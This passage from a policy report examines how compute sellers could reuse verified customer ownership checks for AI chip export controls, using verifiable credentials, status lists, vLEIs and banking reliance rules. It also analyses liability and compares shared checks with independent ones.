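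Some evidence suggests that shorter lifetimes work, although they may help less than the formula predicts. Ma and colleagues simulated cutting the maximum certificate lifetime from 398 days to 90 and found that the total time certificates spent out of date fell by 29 to 67 percent. The formula predicts a drop of about 77 percent if changes are random. The simulated drop was probably smaller partly because many certificates already lasted only 90 days. The Internet Society also points out that outdated certificates in outsiders' hands have multiplied since 2017, even though the maximum lifetime has fallen twice. A shorter lifetime limits how long each outdated certificate can do harm, but it doesn't remove the reasons certificates go out of date.

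The ten-day limit would be hard to apply to company ownership. An authority can check a domain by giving the applicant a random number and having software look for it on the website, so repeating the check takes almost no work. No comparable test can show who owns a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, which may be why the Forum kept a limit of more than a year for organizations. Its schedule supports checking company registers and sanctions lists often, because software can search those too, but it is poor evidence that anyone could verify a chain of owners every ten days.

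The Forum's rules for "extended validation" certificates, which require the most thorough check of a company, are a closer model. The CA/Browser Forum's *EV Guidelines 2.0.4* give each finding its own limit:

- Legal existence, business address and evidence that the company is operating can be up to 398 days old.
- A signatory's authority also lasts 398 days by default, but a contract can let it stand until the applicant or the authority revokes it.
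- Domains follow the shorter general schedule. The Guidelines had their own 398-day figure until July 2026, when the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026) removed it as out of date.

The Guidelines also require screening against government lists, including BIS's Entity List for authorities that operate in the US. Screening is not among the findings an authority may reuse, so the authority apparently has to screen the applicant again for every certificate. The Guidelines do not require a full chain of owners, so they offer no tested time limit for reusing a finding on ownership, the finding that matters most under export rules.

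### Periodic and event-driven review

Banks have two ways to keep ownership information current. Under periodic review, a bank repeats the check on a fixed schedule, perhaps every year for a risky customer and every five years for a safe one. Under event-driven review, it repeats the check after an event such as a change of director or an unexplained payment.

Periodic review is simple to audit, but it can be very slow to catch changes. At the same 10 percent rate of change, a bank that reviewed customers only every five years would have outdated information on about 21 percent of them. It would also spend most of its effort confirming that nothing had changed.

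Event-driven review concentrates effort on customers whose circumstances have changed, but only if the bank learns of the change. If 1 percent of customers a year concealed a change and the bank had no schedule for reviewing them, nearly 5 percent of its five-year-old files would be wrong, and nothing would prompt the bank to correct them.

American rules have moved toward event-driven review. From May 2018, US banks had to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners every time it opened a new account, even if it opened several on the same day. Banks complained that this cost a lot and achieved little. FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026) dropped the requirement in February. A bank now has to check the owners in three situations:

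1. The company opens its first account with the bank.
2. The bank learns of facts that cast reasonable doubt on what it was told before.
3. The bank's own risk procedures call for a check.

In the third situation, the bank can reuse its earlier information if the customer confirms, even orally, that it is still correct. The bank must keep a record of the confirmation. If the customer can't confirm the information, or the bank has reason to doubt it, the bank must repeat the full check.

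FinCEN thought the change was unlikely to undermine the system but gave no figures for how often the repeated checks had found a new owner. It also cited a presidential order to cut the cost of regulation. The decision is therefore better evidence that repeated checks were a burden than that they were useless.

The change would also carry more risk for compute than for banking. A bank sees its customer's payments every day, so it has a fair chance of noticing when a new owner starts moving money. A distributor that sells sixteen servers may never hear from the buyer again, and a cloud provider's usage data won't show a share sale. Asking customers to confirm that nothing has changed won't catch one that is hiding its new owner.

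FinCEN's relief also applies only within one bank. When the same company opens its first account at another bank, that bank has to identify and verify the owners itself. So the order supports reusing a finding over time, but not passing it between institutions, which a compute credential would require.

An issuer of compute credentials would probably need to review ownership both when it changes and on a fixed schedule. Customers would have to report changes within days, and the issuer would subscribe to alerts from company registers where they exist. It would also recheck the whole ownership chain every 90 days, in case a customer had not reported a change.

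The seller would still have to act on what it learns on its own. If a distributor reads in a newspaper that a Shanghai company has bought the Toronto start-up, it can't rely on the start-up's credential to ship the servers, even if the credential is valid for another two months.

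## Issuing, presenting and revoking a customer credential

A certificate of incorporation is easy to forge, so a seller that receives one usually has to ask the company register whether it is real. A verifiable credential carries a digital signature that the seller can check instead. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley et al., 2025) describes the format that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, recommends for such credentials.

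A credential is a file of claims. Each claim has a subject, a property and a value, such as "the Toronto start-up", "headquarters country" and "Canada". The issuer adds its name, a signature and usually the dates between which the credential is valid. It signs with a private key, a long secret number that only it should have. Anyone can use the issuer's published public key to check that the private key made the signature and that nobody, including the start-up, has altered the file since.

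The start-up keeps the credential in a wallet, a program that stores credentials and keys. When a cloud provider asks who the start-up is, the wallet sends a presentation, which contains all or part of the credential and, normally, the start-up's own signature. The provider can check the signatures without contacting the issuer.

These checks show that a credential is authentic and current but not, as Sporny and colleagues stress, that its claims are true. If a false share register misled the issuer, the credential will be wrong but its signature will still be valid. The seller therefore has to decide which issuers to accept, and for which claims. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (Alkhraishi, Andrieu and colleagues, 2026) describes a new specification that would let an organization publish, in a standard form, which issuers it recognizes. BIS or an industry group could use it to name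 the issuers that compute sellers may accept.

A credential also doesn't entitle its holder to anything. Sporny and colleagues say the standard shouldn't be used for authorization without a separate authorization framework. The cloud provider still has to decide whether to rent to the customer.

### Showing only some of the fields

A seller may need to know where a customer has its headquarters but not where the founders live. With selective disclosure, the customer can show the first field and hide the second without breaking the signature. One method is SD-JWT, which Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, turned into an internet standard. It works in five steps:

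1. For each field, the issuer makes a small package that contains a random string, the field's name and its value.
2. The issuer runs each package through a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, but nobody can work backward from the fingerprint to the data.
3. The issuer signs a file that contains only the fingerprints, and gives the customer the signed file and all the packages.
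4. The customer sends the seller the signed file and the packages it wants to reveal.
5. The seller computes the fingerprint of each package it received and looks for it in the signed file.

The random string stops a seller from guessing the hidden field. There are only about 200 countries, so without the string a seller could compute the fingerprint of every country's name and see which one matched.

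Selective disclosure also lets a dishonest customer mislead a seller. In an example from Sporny and colleagues, someone is a staff member in a university's computing department and a student in its economics department. If the university issues each fact separately, that person can present "staff member" with "department of economics" and appear to be on the economics staff. A compute customer could similarly show its list of owners but hide the field showing that the issuer verified them poorly. The issuer can prevent this by packaging the owners, the date of the evidence and the depth of the check together, so that the customer must show all three or none. Sellers should also reject any presentation that lacks a field they require.

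SD-JWT lets a customer hide fields, but two sellers can still tell that they are dealing with the same customer because both receive the same signature and fingerprints. BBS signatures avoid this because the customer's wallet computes a new proof for each seller. The proof shows that the issuer signed the revealed fields without disclosing the signature itself. In August 2026 the W3C was still waiting for the Internet Engineering Task Force, another standards body, to finalize the method underlying the W3C's BBS specification, according to Alkhraishi and colleagues.

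SD-JWT is probably the better choice for compute. A cloud provider has to know a customer's name to sign a contract, so hiding the credential's signature would protect very little.

### The status list

The signature on a credential can't show whether the issuer has since revoked it. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) describes a simple way for an issuer to announce revocations. The issuer publishes a long string of zeros and ones in which each credential has its own position. A one means the issuer has revoked the credential, and a zero means it hasn't. The credential contains the list's web address and the credential's position number. The seller downloads the list, checks the signature on it and reads the digit at that position.

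Because the seller downloads the whole list, the issuer can't see which credential the seller is checking. The list has at least 131,072 positions by default and takes up 16 kilobytes at that size. When the issuer has revoked only a handful of credentials, the list compresses to a few hundred bytes.

Revocation is permanent, but an issuer can also suspend a credential and restore it later. It can publish separate lists for revocations and suspensions and give each credential a position in both. A "refresh" signal can show that a newer version of a credential exists without invalidating the old one.

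A long list does little to protect customers' privacy when there are few of them. If an issuer has only 300 compute customers and one digit changes the day after newspapers report a takeover, it's easy to guess which customer that digit belongs to. Longley and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

They also point out that a seller that has once seen a credential can keep watching its position. This would invade the privacy of someone proving their age in a bar, so they suggest that issuers could reissue credentials every three months with new positions. But a server maker that takes Pandan's order in November and delivers in February has a good reason to watch, because it would learn of a revocation before the servers shipped, without asking Pandan.

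### Credentials for companies

Compute sellers could build on an existing worldwide identifier for companies, the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). It is a 20-character code that financial firms use to tell companies apart. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) runs the system, and anyone can search its records for free. A record contains the company's legal name, register number, legal address and headquarters address. It can also name the company's direct and ultimate parents, which are the companies that include it in their consolidated accounts.

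This parent information would have helped with only one of the two companies in the Pandan order. If the game studio in Singapore had an LEI and had reported its parent, its record would show the company in Hangzhou. Pandan's record would probably show no parent, because an individual owns 60 percent of it and individuals don't publish consolidated accounts. The Shenzhen fund's 12 percent stake wouldn't appear either. Companies can also give a reason for not reporting a parent, and they supply much of the information themselves.

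An LEI is public, so quoting one doesn't prove who is quoting it. The verifiable LEI (vLEI) adds a signature to provide that proof. GLEIF approves qualified issuers, which according to its *vLEI Ecosystem Governance Framework Primary Document* (2026) can issue credentials to companies and to people who represent them in official or functional roles. A chief executive has an official role, while a head of purchasing would more likely have a functional one.

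The role credential links an employee to the company through a chain of signatures. GLEIF authorizes the qualified issuer, and the issuer gives the company its credential. The company's authorized representative then signs an authorization that specifies the employee's role, and the issuer signs the role credential. GLEIF's *Trust Assurance Framework* (2026) refers to documents that the issuer's staff can use to validate the employee's name and official role. A seller can follow the chain from the employee's signature back to GLEIF.

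The company, rather than a person, should probably hold the company's credential. If Pandan's head of purchasing held it, she could take it with her when she left. If Pandan holds it and she has only a role credential, the issuer can revoke hers without revoking Pandan's. However, this means keeping two credentials current, and the company has to report every departure. Her job title also doesn't show how much she may spend, so the server maker would still want the board resolution for a $35 million order.

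vLEIs use a different data format from the W3C's. Sporny and colleagues list it among the formats that share many of the same concepts, but a seller would need software that reads both, or a converter.

The European Union is planning a broader system called European Business Wallets. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025, building on the EU's existing digital identity framework, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation on the establishment of European Business Wallets* (2026). A company could use its wallet to prove its identity, verify other companies, sign documents, and store and share licenses, permits and certificates, as Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts general approach on European Business Wallet, with national flexibilities* reports. The company could also manage who is allowed to act for it, according to Biometric Update's *EU Council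 advances business wallet framework for corporate digital identity*.

The business wallet was not yet law when the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its negotiating position on June 9, 2026. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own, so talks between the two could not start. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes for digital wallets to streamline cross-border business verification* reports that EU leaders want a final agreement before the end of 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes feedback period on Regulation* says public bodies would have to accept the wallets for certain purposes within 24 months after the law enters into force. That duty would not cover a GPU cloud, which isn't a public body, and it may not apply until around the end of 2028 even if negotiators meet the deadline.

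| | What it proves | Ownership | End use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEI record | Which company a code refers to | Parent companies, if reported | Nothing |
| Company vLEI | The holder of a key acts for the company with that LEI | Nothing beyond the LEI record | Nothing |
| Role vLEI | A named person has a stated role there | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU business wallet, as proposed | The company's identity and who may act for it | Only what a document in the wallet shows | Only what a document in the wallet shows |

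The wallet can hold evidence of ownership, but someone has to produce it first. The last two columns are nearly empty because these systems mainly help companies sign contracts and file documents.

### The fields of a compute credential

Under the W3C standard, anyone can define new fields and publish what they mean, so compute sellers could agree on a credential type for their customers. The following design is an invented example for the Toronto start-up and leaves out anything about a particular deal.

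| Field | Entry | What a seller does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Legal name, Canadian register number, LEI, public key | Compares it with the name on the contract |
| Headquarters | Canada, with the office address and where the board meets | Applies the headquarters test |
| Ultimate parent | None | Applies the parent test |
| Owners | Two founders with 45 percent each, an employee trust with 10 | Screens the names |
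| Ownership date | July 1 | Works out how old the evidence is |
| Depth of check | Government register, full share register, passports, no site visit | Decides what to check itself |
| Screening date | July 1, with the lists used | Screens again against today's lists |
| Expiry | September 29 | Refuses the credential after this date |
| Status | List addresses and position numbers | Looks for a suspension or revocation |

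The credential expires 90 days after the date of the ownership evidence, regardless of when the issuer signs it. It records the depth of check as a list of what the issuer did, because a seller would learn little from a label such as "high assurance" about the layer of ownership that worries them.

Sporny and colleagues encourage issuers to limit detail by using abstract claims, such as "over 21" instead of a date of birth. The equivalent here would be a single field showing whether the company is a restricted-country company. This would protect the founders' privacy and be quick to check, but the issuer would be making a legal judgment for every seller. For an export check, including the names and percentages is worth the loss of privacy.

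A start-up can reveal the contents of its signed credential in stages. The seller can screen the owners' names first. If a founder has the same name as someone under sanctions, the seller can ask for her date of birth, and the start-up can release only that part of the credential. Her home address can stay hidden unless the match remains unresolved.

Sellers also have to store what they receive. Sporny and colleagues advise them to keep no more data than the transaction needs, but the EAR requires exporters to keep their records for five years. Four sellers would then each hold a signed file on the founders, and those files would be a good target for thieves. Selective disclosure reduces the amount of data in each file.

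### Issuing the credential

On July 1 the issuer collects the start-up's register entry, share register and passports, and screens the names. It also sends the start-up a random number, which the start-up signs with its private key to show that it controls the key. The issuer then assigns the credential a random position on each status list and signs it.

A weak check at this stage is the most damaging ordinary failure, because it passes the same error to all four sellers and none of them can detect it from the signature. Warning signs include a vague depth-of-check field and supposedly unrelated customers of one issuer who share an address or director. The most reliable way to find weak checks is to have someone else repeat a random sample of them from the original sources and count the differences.

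Someone who steals the issuer's private key can sign a credential for a company that doesn't exist, and that credential can pass every check. The status list may not help, because every position starts at zero, including those the issuer has never assigned, so a forged credential that points to an unassigned position looks valid.

An issuer could detect that its key was stolen by finding a credential it has no record of, but it normally doesn't see the credentials that customers present. Alkhraishi and colleagues describe a planned defense in which issuers would publish a list of compact fingerprints of the credentials they have issued. The defense is mainly meant for future quantum computers, but it should also expose a credential forged with a stolen key, as long as the thief can't change the published list.

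Requiring more than one signature also makes a credential harder to forge. RapidLEI, a company that sells LEIs, says two of a qualified issuer's representatives must sign a company's vLEI, so a thief would need both keys. If a key leaks, the issuer has to replace it, sellers have to stop accepting the old one, and every customer whose credential depends on it needs a new credential. US government guidance, which Sporny and colleagues cite, recommends using a signing key for only one to three years even if nothing goes wrong.

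### A rental request

In August the start-up asks a cloud provider for 300 H100s. The cloud tells it which fields to show and sends a random number. The start-up's wallet signs a presentation that includes those fields, the random number and the cloud's name. The cloud then checks that:

1. It accepts this issuer, and the issuer's signature is genuine.
2. The credential has not expired, and the ownership evidence is recent enough.
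3. The start-up's key signed the cloud's own random number and name.
4. The status lists show no suspension or revocation.
5. Today's sanctions and export lists contain none of the names.

Software can do all of this in seconds. A presentation is only data, so a dishonest employee at the cloud could copy it and send it to another provider. The random number and the cloud's name protect against this. The copy would fail because the other provider would have chosen a different random number.

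Each claim should also identify the company it is about. Sporny and colleagues allow "bearer" credentials, which work like concert tickets and leave out the subject's identifier. These would suit a low-risk purchase, but a compute customer could give one to anyone.

The cloud still needs to know what the chips are for. For this, the W3C standard offers the self-asserted credential, which the holder issues itself. The start-up can sign a statement that it wants 300 H100s to train speech models and will not sublet them, and send it with the issuer's credential. The signature doesn't make the statement more reliable, but the start-up can't easily deny having made it. The cloud should label the statement as self-asserted in its file, so that nobody later mistakes it for something the issuer verified.

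Suppose the start-up lends its credential to a company in Shenzhen. The random number can't prevent this, because the start-up is willing to sign whatever the cloud sends. The cloud would have to notice other signs, such as payments from an unknown company, administrators logging in from Shenzhen, or a contract signed by someone without a role at the start-up. It can make lending riskier by requiring the same key to sign the presentation and the contract, which makes the start-up legally responsible for the rental. If the start-up still lets the other company use the chips, it is subletting, and the cloud must catch this through monitoring.

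Someone who steals the start-up's private key produces some of the same signs, but the start-up doesn't know about the contract and may find out only when an invoice arrives. Keeping the key in a hardware device makes theft harder, and the cloud provider can phone one of the start-up's directors before it accepts a large order. The issuer should revoke the credential as soon as the start-up reports the theft, even though every fact in it is still true.

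The cloud provider saves the presentation and the status list it checked. An issuer can also offer past versions of its list, so an investigator could later confirm that the credential was valid on the day of the contract.

### A new owner in September

On September 8 the company in Shanghai buys 60 percent of the start-up. The start-up has seven days to report the sale and does so on September 14. The issuer suspends the credential the same day, before verifying the report, because it can lift the suspension if the report turns out to be wrong. The cloud providers download the list once a day, so by September 15 they all know they can no longer rely on the credential.

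The issuer examines the purchase, revokes the old credential on September 16 and issues a new one that names the Shanghai parent. The start-up hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. Each cloud provider reads the new credential and decides whether it can keep serving the start-up, and a data center abroad that rents it only 300 H100s may still be well under the threshold. If the issuer only revoked the old credential, the cloud providers wouldn't know whether the customer had a new owner, a stolen key or a forged passport.

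The issuer could publish the reason in the status list, since the standard allows short messages as well as zeros and ones. But anyone who knows the start-up's position in the list could read it, perhaps before the companies had announced the deal. Longley and colleagues urge issuers to consider what such messages reveal. It would be safer to tell the affected sellers privately, although the customer would have to tell the issuer who those sellers are.

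In this example, seven days passed between the sale and the last cloud's download of the status list. That delay matters little for a small start-up, but a customer with 10,000 H100s running at their 8-bit peak could complete about 12 percent of a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run in that time. Most of the delay was the wait for the customer's report, so checking the list every hour would have saved less than a day.

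Late revocation is visible afterward if the issuer records when the sale happened, when it learned of the sale and when it updated the list. Long gaps between the first two dates suggest that customers report late or that the issuer isn't watching company registers, while a long gap between the last two is the issuer's fault.

One body can issue a credential and another can revoke it. Longley and colleagues allow an organization other than the issuer to publish the status list, so a government could keep the power to suspend customers. If it discovered a front company, it could then warn every seller within a day. An official could also cut off an innocent company from every seller at once, so the rules would need a quick appeals process.

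### When the status list is unavailable

If a seller can't download the list, the standard's procedure ends in an error, and the seller has to decide whether to refuse to go ahead or rely on the last list it has for a grace period.

Refusing a sale of servers does little harm, because a one-day delay hardly matters when delivery takes months. Shutting down a running rental does much more. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, 300 idle H100s cost about $21,600 a day, and the customer may lose any unsaved work. An outage at one large issuer could interrupt hundreds of honest customers at once.

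A grace period creates a different risk. A customer that expects the issuer to revoke its credential could attack the issuer's server to stop it from announcing the revocation. The longer the grace period, the more the customer gains from such an attack.

A sensible rule would require sellers to have that day's list before they ship chips, open an account or expand a rental, but let existing rentals continue for up to 72 hours on the last list they had. The issuer can build this limit into the list by setting it to expire three days after publication. The issuer should also store copies with several hosting companies, so that an accident or attack is less likely to make the list unavailable.

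The customer can send the seller a recent signed copy of the revocation list when presenting the credential. The seller should check the copy's date, because a customer whose credential was just revoked could send an older list that doesn't show the revocation. If the list has expired and the order is unusually urgent, the seller has good reason to wait.

### Privacy from the issuer and between clouds

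Downloading the whole list is supposed to keep the issuer from learning which sellers a customer uses, but a dishonest issuer can get around this. Longley and colleagues explain that it could create a separate list for each credential, so that every download would show that a seller was dealing with that customer. A unique signing key for each credential would work in much the same way.

This would be commercially valuable. A large cloud company that also issued credentials could find out that one of its customers was negotiating with a competitor. Customers can detect this tracking by comparing their credentials to see whether each has a different list address or key. Sellers can protect customers by fetching lists on a fixed schedule through a network that the issuer doesn't run. Very short-lived credentials create the same problem again, because the issuer may see a renewal request each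 time the customer needs to show one.

An issuer that can't track customers can't notice when someone uses one credential at 20 cloud providers in a week. Adding up a customer's compute across providers therefore requires some loss of the customer's privacy. Sporny and colleagues accept that linking a person's activities is sometimes required, as in programs that detect patients collecting the same controlled drug from several pharmacies.

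A compute customer's credential could include its own LEI and that of its ultimate parent. Three subsidiaries of one company would have different LEIs, but their credentials would show the same parent LEI. Cloud providers could use the parent LEI to match their records, through private set intersection or a body that holds the totals. The providers would learn more about each other's customers than they do today, unless that body told them only when a total had crossed a limit.

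## Relying on another party's check, and who is liable

If a cloud provider relies on a credential whose issuer failed to identify the customer's real owner, someone has to be liable for the mistake. Banks have long faced this problem because their customers often open accounts at other banks, and banking rules are fairly clear about who is liable.

### What banking law allows

Under the FATF's Recommendation 17, countries may let a bank rely on someone else for the first three of the four parts of a customer check: identity, beneficial owners and purpose. The bank must still do the fourth part, monitoring its accounts, itself. The US customer identification rule of 2003 also allows reliance. The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 10, 2027, mostly follows the FATF.

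| | FATF Recommendation 17 | US customer identification rule | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom a bank may rely on | A third party that is under supervision for its customer checks and record-keeping | Another financial institution that has the same customer, an anti-money-laundering program and a federal regulator | Another business with duties under the regulation, or a foreign one with equivalent duties and supervision |
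| What it must have | The findings immediately, and copies of the documents without delay on request | A contract, and a certification every year that the other institution has its program in place | The findings, and supporting documents on request, within five working days |
| Who stays responsible | The relying bank | The relying bank, unless its reliance was reasonable and it has the contract and certifications | The relying bank |

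The main disagreement, shown in the last row, is over who is liable for a bad check. Under the FATF and EU rules, a bank can rely on another institution's check but remains responsible if that check is bad. American regulators said when they issued their rule that they would not hold a bank responsible for the other institution's failure if the bank had met the conditions. This is a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from penalties if it does certain things. A similar provision covers beneficial owners.

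Recommendation 17 applies when a bank relies on a third party, meaning the bank accepts a check done under the third party's own procedures, usually on someone who was already the third party's customer. It doesn't apply to outsourcing, where the bank hires a firm to carry out the bank's own procedures under the bank's control.

A GPU cloud provider that pays a verification firm to check the Toronto start-up is outsourcing, and it can tell the firm to trace every holding company. If the start-up instead presents a credential in August that was issued in July, accepting it means relying on a check the provider had no say in. The provider can only read what the issuer did and decide whether that was enough. The American safe harbor covers only reliance, so a bank that outsources remains responsible for the verification firm's mistakes. The EU regulation also forbids a bank to outsource the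 decision to accept a customer.

A company that only issued compute credentials would probably not qualify under any of the three rules, since no law would require it to check anyone and no regulator would supervise it. A bank would qualify, and it also sees its customers' payments, but its checks may not be thorough enough for export controls. A bank that records only owners of 25 percent or more would leave out the Shenzhen fund that owns 12 percent of Pandan.

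In November 2026, FinCEN proposed letting banks get the names of a company's owners from a third party instead of from the company, as long as the company certifies that the names are accurate (Holland & Knight, *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions*, 2026). The proposal is not yet in force, according to Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026), and comments are due by January 19, 2027. It would also make permanent the February relief from repeated ownership checks, a change WilmerHale welcomes in *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

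A bank that gets owners' names from a third party would still have to verify the owners, so it would not be relying on the third party's check. But compute sellers could copy the idea of combining two sources. The credential's issuer would supply the evidence, and the customer would sign a statement on the day of the sale that nothing had changed. The statement might remind a customer that had forgotten to report a sale of shares, but it won't stop a customer from hiding an owner.

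### What a credential would do for a seller under the EAR

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) have no general provision like the Financial Action Task Force's Recommendation 17, so a seller has to work out how far it can rely on a credential from the EAR's rules on knowledge.

The argument for relying on a credential starts with *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's general advice to sellers. A seller that sees no red flags may rely on what the customer tells it, and has no duty to "go behind" the customer's statements unless the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) expressly require it. If a seller may rely on the customer's word alone, it should have more reason to rely on the same claim once an independent issuer has checked it against a share register. The credential also gives the seller a signed, dated record of what it saw before the sale,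 which would help if investigators later asked what it knew.

This argument is strong for a simple sale. When the Toronto start-up buys sixteen servers from a distributor for its own office, the important facts about the start-up are its identity and ownership, and a recent credential covers both.

It is harder for a seller to rely on its customer's word when the customer is a foreign data center. The seller can do so only where the EAR contains no express requirement to inquire, and Holland & Knight reads Note 3 as an "affirmative obligation" to obtain information about the data center's customer checks. Even a perfect credential for Pandan could have left the server maker with no information about the game studio that wanted 600 chips.

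A credential also can't clear most red flags. BIS's guidance, as of January 2026, begins its list with 12 general ones, including a buyer who pays cash for something very expensive, declines routine installation, or gives a shipping agent as the final destination. Eleven of the 12 depend at least partly on the order. The exception is a customer with little or no business background. Pandan's request to have the servers delivered to a freight forwarder in December would have needed an explanation no matter who had vouched for its owners.

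A credential could help more with some of the later red flags. One is a new customer whose senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a company on the Entity List. The credential sketched for the Toronto start-up lists owners but not managers, so it would need another field to help detect this overlap.

BIS tells sellers not to "self-blind", which means cutting off information that would normally reach them. A distributor might do this by telling its sales staff that any customer with a valid credential needs no further questions. If a customer turns out to be a front, that instruction could make the distributor's position worse, because BIS usually treats a policy of avoiding bad news as an aggravating factor. BIS can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the company. If one salesperson hears at a trade fair that the start-up has a new Chinese owner, BIS may treat the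 distributor as knowing this, even if its compliance department saw only a valid credential.

Some requirements apply regardless of what the seller knows. Chips for an American-owned data center in Malaysia are exempt from the five-country license requirement. If a credential wrongly lists the data center's ultimate parent as American, a seller that ships without a license has probably broken the rule, even if it was careful. BIS might reduce the penalty because the seller relied on the credential, but the credential would not make the shipment legal.

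### Whether BIS accepts anyone else's word

BIS does not appear to have recognized a third party's statement about a customer's identity or ownership as a substitute for the seller's own inquiry. Under Note 3, a seller could offer a credential as evidence, but it would have no special status.

BIS uses outside parties to check chips. Its January 2026 policy on sales to China requires a qualified testing laboratory to review every shipment before it leaves the United States, according to the Federal Register. The laboratory can test the chips, but the policy relies on the Chinese recipient to check who uses them.

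The rules for chip factories contain something closer to a credential. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to presume that certain advanced chips from foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, need a license. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (BIS, 2025) presents the rule as a response to public requests for more due diligence procedures. A foundry could overcome the presumption in three ways, which involved approved chip designers, approved packaging companies, or "authorized" designers who met set criteria. Companies must apply to BIS to join the approved lists (BIS, 2026).

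So a foundry can rely on a status that someone else has checked, but for the approved lists, BIS does the checking. This model would be workable for compute. BIS could list approved tenants or issuers and let sellers rely on the list. Sellers who want this can ask for it in their comments on the November rule, and the foundry rule suggests that BIS sometimes listens to comments.

A status that depends on BIS can also disappear quickly. The November rule narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is located. For example, Holland & Knight notes that designers headquartered in Israel can no longer count as "authorized", and expects immediate disruption for those that BIS has not already approved. A seller whose process relied on such a status would have had to change that process the same day.

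BIS's guidance mentions one document that can settle a red flag, an advisory opinion from BIS itself. If a chip factory has a bridge or tunnel to another building that makes advanced chips, the seller has to treat both buildings as one facility, but a BIS opinion that the first factory's technology isn't advanced settles the red flag. An industry credential doesn't have this effect, and sellers still in doubt after their inquiries have to drop the sale or take the matter to BIS.

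### One shared check or five separate ones

Even if the law gave sellers full credit for a shared check, a shared check might let through more front companies, which hide the real customer, than separate checks would. Suppose that any check catches 70 percent of front companies, and that a front company applies to five cloud providers, each of which runs its own independent check. The 70 percent figure is assumed only to compare the arrangements.

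All five providers catch the company with a probability of 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or about 17 percent. The company therefore gets at least one acceptance 83 percent of the time:

1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> = 0.83

If all five providers rely on one shared check instead, the company passes only 30 percent of the time, but when it does, all five accept it. The average number of acceptances is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 in both cases.

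Which arrangement is safer depends on how many providers the company needs. The shared check is much safer if the company wants a few hundred chips and any provider will do. It is also safer if the company needs two providers, because the company then succeeds 30 percent of the time against the shared check and 47 percent against independent checks. Independent checks are safer if the company needs three providers at once, as it might when it wants a very large amount of compute and no single provider has enough free chips. It then succeeds 16 percent of the time against independent checks and 30 percent against the shared one.

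Now suppose the customer can choose among three issuers, each of which makes an independent check, and every provider accepts a credential from any of them. A front company that fails with one issuer can try the next, which gives it a 66 percent chance of getting a credential. All five providers would accept that credential, so the expected number of acceptances is 3.3. This is more than twice as many as before, although each check is as good as it was.

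Separate checks may also be less independent than they look. Five compliance departments that search the same company register and buy the same ownership database will tend to miss the same owners. Suppose no provider can catch a quarter of front companies because those sources don't reveal them, and each provider catches about 93 percent of the rest. Each check still catches 70 percent overall, but now 47 percent of front companies get at least one acceptance, and 25 percent get all five.

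| Arrangement | At least one acceptance | At least three | All five | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent checks | 83% | 16% | 0.2% | 1.5 |
| Five checks with the same databases | 47% | 25% | 25% | 1.5 |
| One shared check | 30% | 30% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Any of three issuers | 66% | 66% | 66% | 3.3 |

In the second row, the providers pay for five checks but get about as much assurance as one would give. This weakens the usual objection that a shared credential creates a single point of failure, because the databases may already be one. Providers that want independent checks have to collect different evidence, for instance by visiting the customer's office or asking its bank who pays the bills.

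A shared check could also have a catch rate above 70 percent. If five providers would each have spent $2,000, one issuer could spend $10,000 on the same customer and investigate the holding companies much more thoroughly. If that raised the catch rate to 90 percent, the average number of acceptances would fall from 1.5 to 0.5. Depending on its incentives, though, the issuer might keep the extra money or cut its price instead of paying for a deeper check.

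Sharing refusals may be even more useful than sharing approvals. Suppose the front company applies to the five providers one after another, they check independently, and the first refusal makes all the later ones refuse too. The company then has a 30 percent chance of being accepted by the first provider, a 9 percent chance of being accepted by the first two, and so on, for an average of 0.43 acceptances. The same rule would stop a rejected applicant from trying another issuer.

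A rule that one provider's refusal binds all the others would harm honest customers. If each check wrongly refuses 2 percent of them, nearly 10 percent of those who apply to five providers would be wrongly refused at least once, and every provider they approached afterward would turn them away. With a single shared check, 2 percent would be wrongly refused. The next provider should therefore be told the reason for a refusal and look more closely at the applicant, rather than reject the applicant automatically. The antitrust limits on what competitors can share could also apply to refusals.

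### Who pays for a mistake

Under the Export Control Reform Act, a civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction. Pandan's servers cost about $35 million, so a serious mistake in that sale could cost the server maker up to $70 million. WilmerHale notes that the data center may also be liable under the November rule. If both companies relied on the same false credential, both could be liable.

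Private contracts can shift some of the loss. Katten recommends that data centers have customers state what they will use the chips for, including training, and forbid resale and use by restricted-country companies. The contracts should also let data centers audit customers and suspend or end service. Lenders can make an export violation an event of default, which lets them demand repayment. These terms give a seller or operator someone to sue, but they don't bind BIS, and a front company is unlikely to have $70 million to pay a claim.

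The law could leave all liability with the seller, as the FATF and EU rules do with banks. This would keep sellers alert and require no new law. But a careful seller would then repeat much of the check anyway, and the customer would have a credential that sellers hesitate to rely on. The issuer would also have little to lose from a mistake except its reputation and any payments its contracts required.

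A safe harbor would give sellers a real reason to accept credentials. Congress has already created one for chips in another setting. Mayer Brown (2026) describes Section 5949, which restricts certain semiconductor products and services in the federal government's critical systems and has safe harbor provisions for contractors. Under the statute, a contractor may reasonably rely on its suppliers' certifications and need not commission independent audits. This would be too generous for export controls, where the customer who signs may be the one trying to deceive the seller. A safe harbor for compute could have narrower conditions:

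1. The issuer was on an approved list on the day of the sale, and the evidence behind the credential was recent enough.
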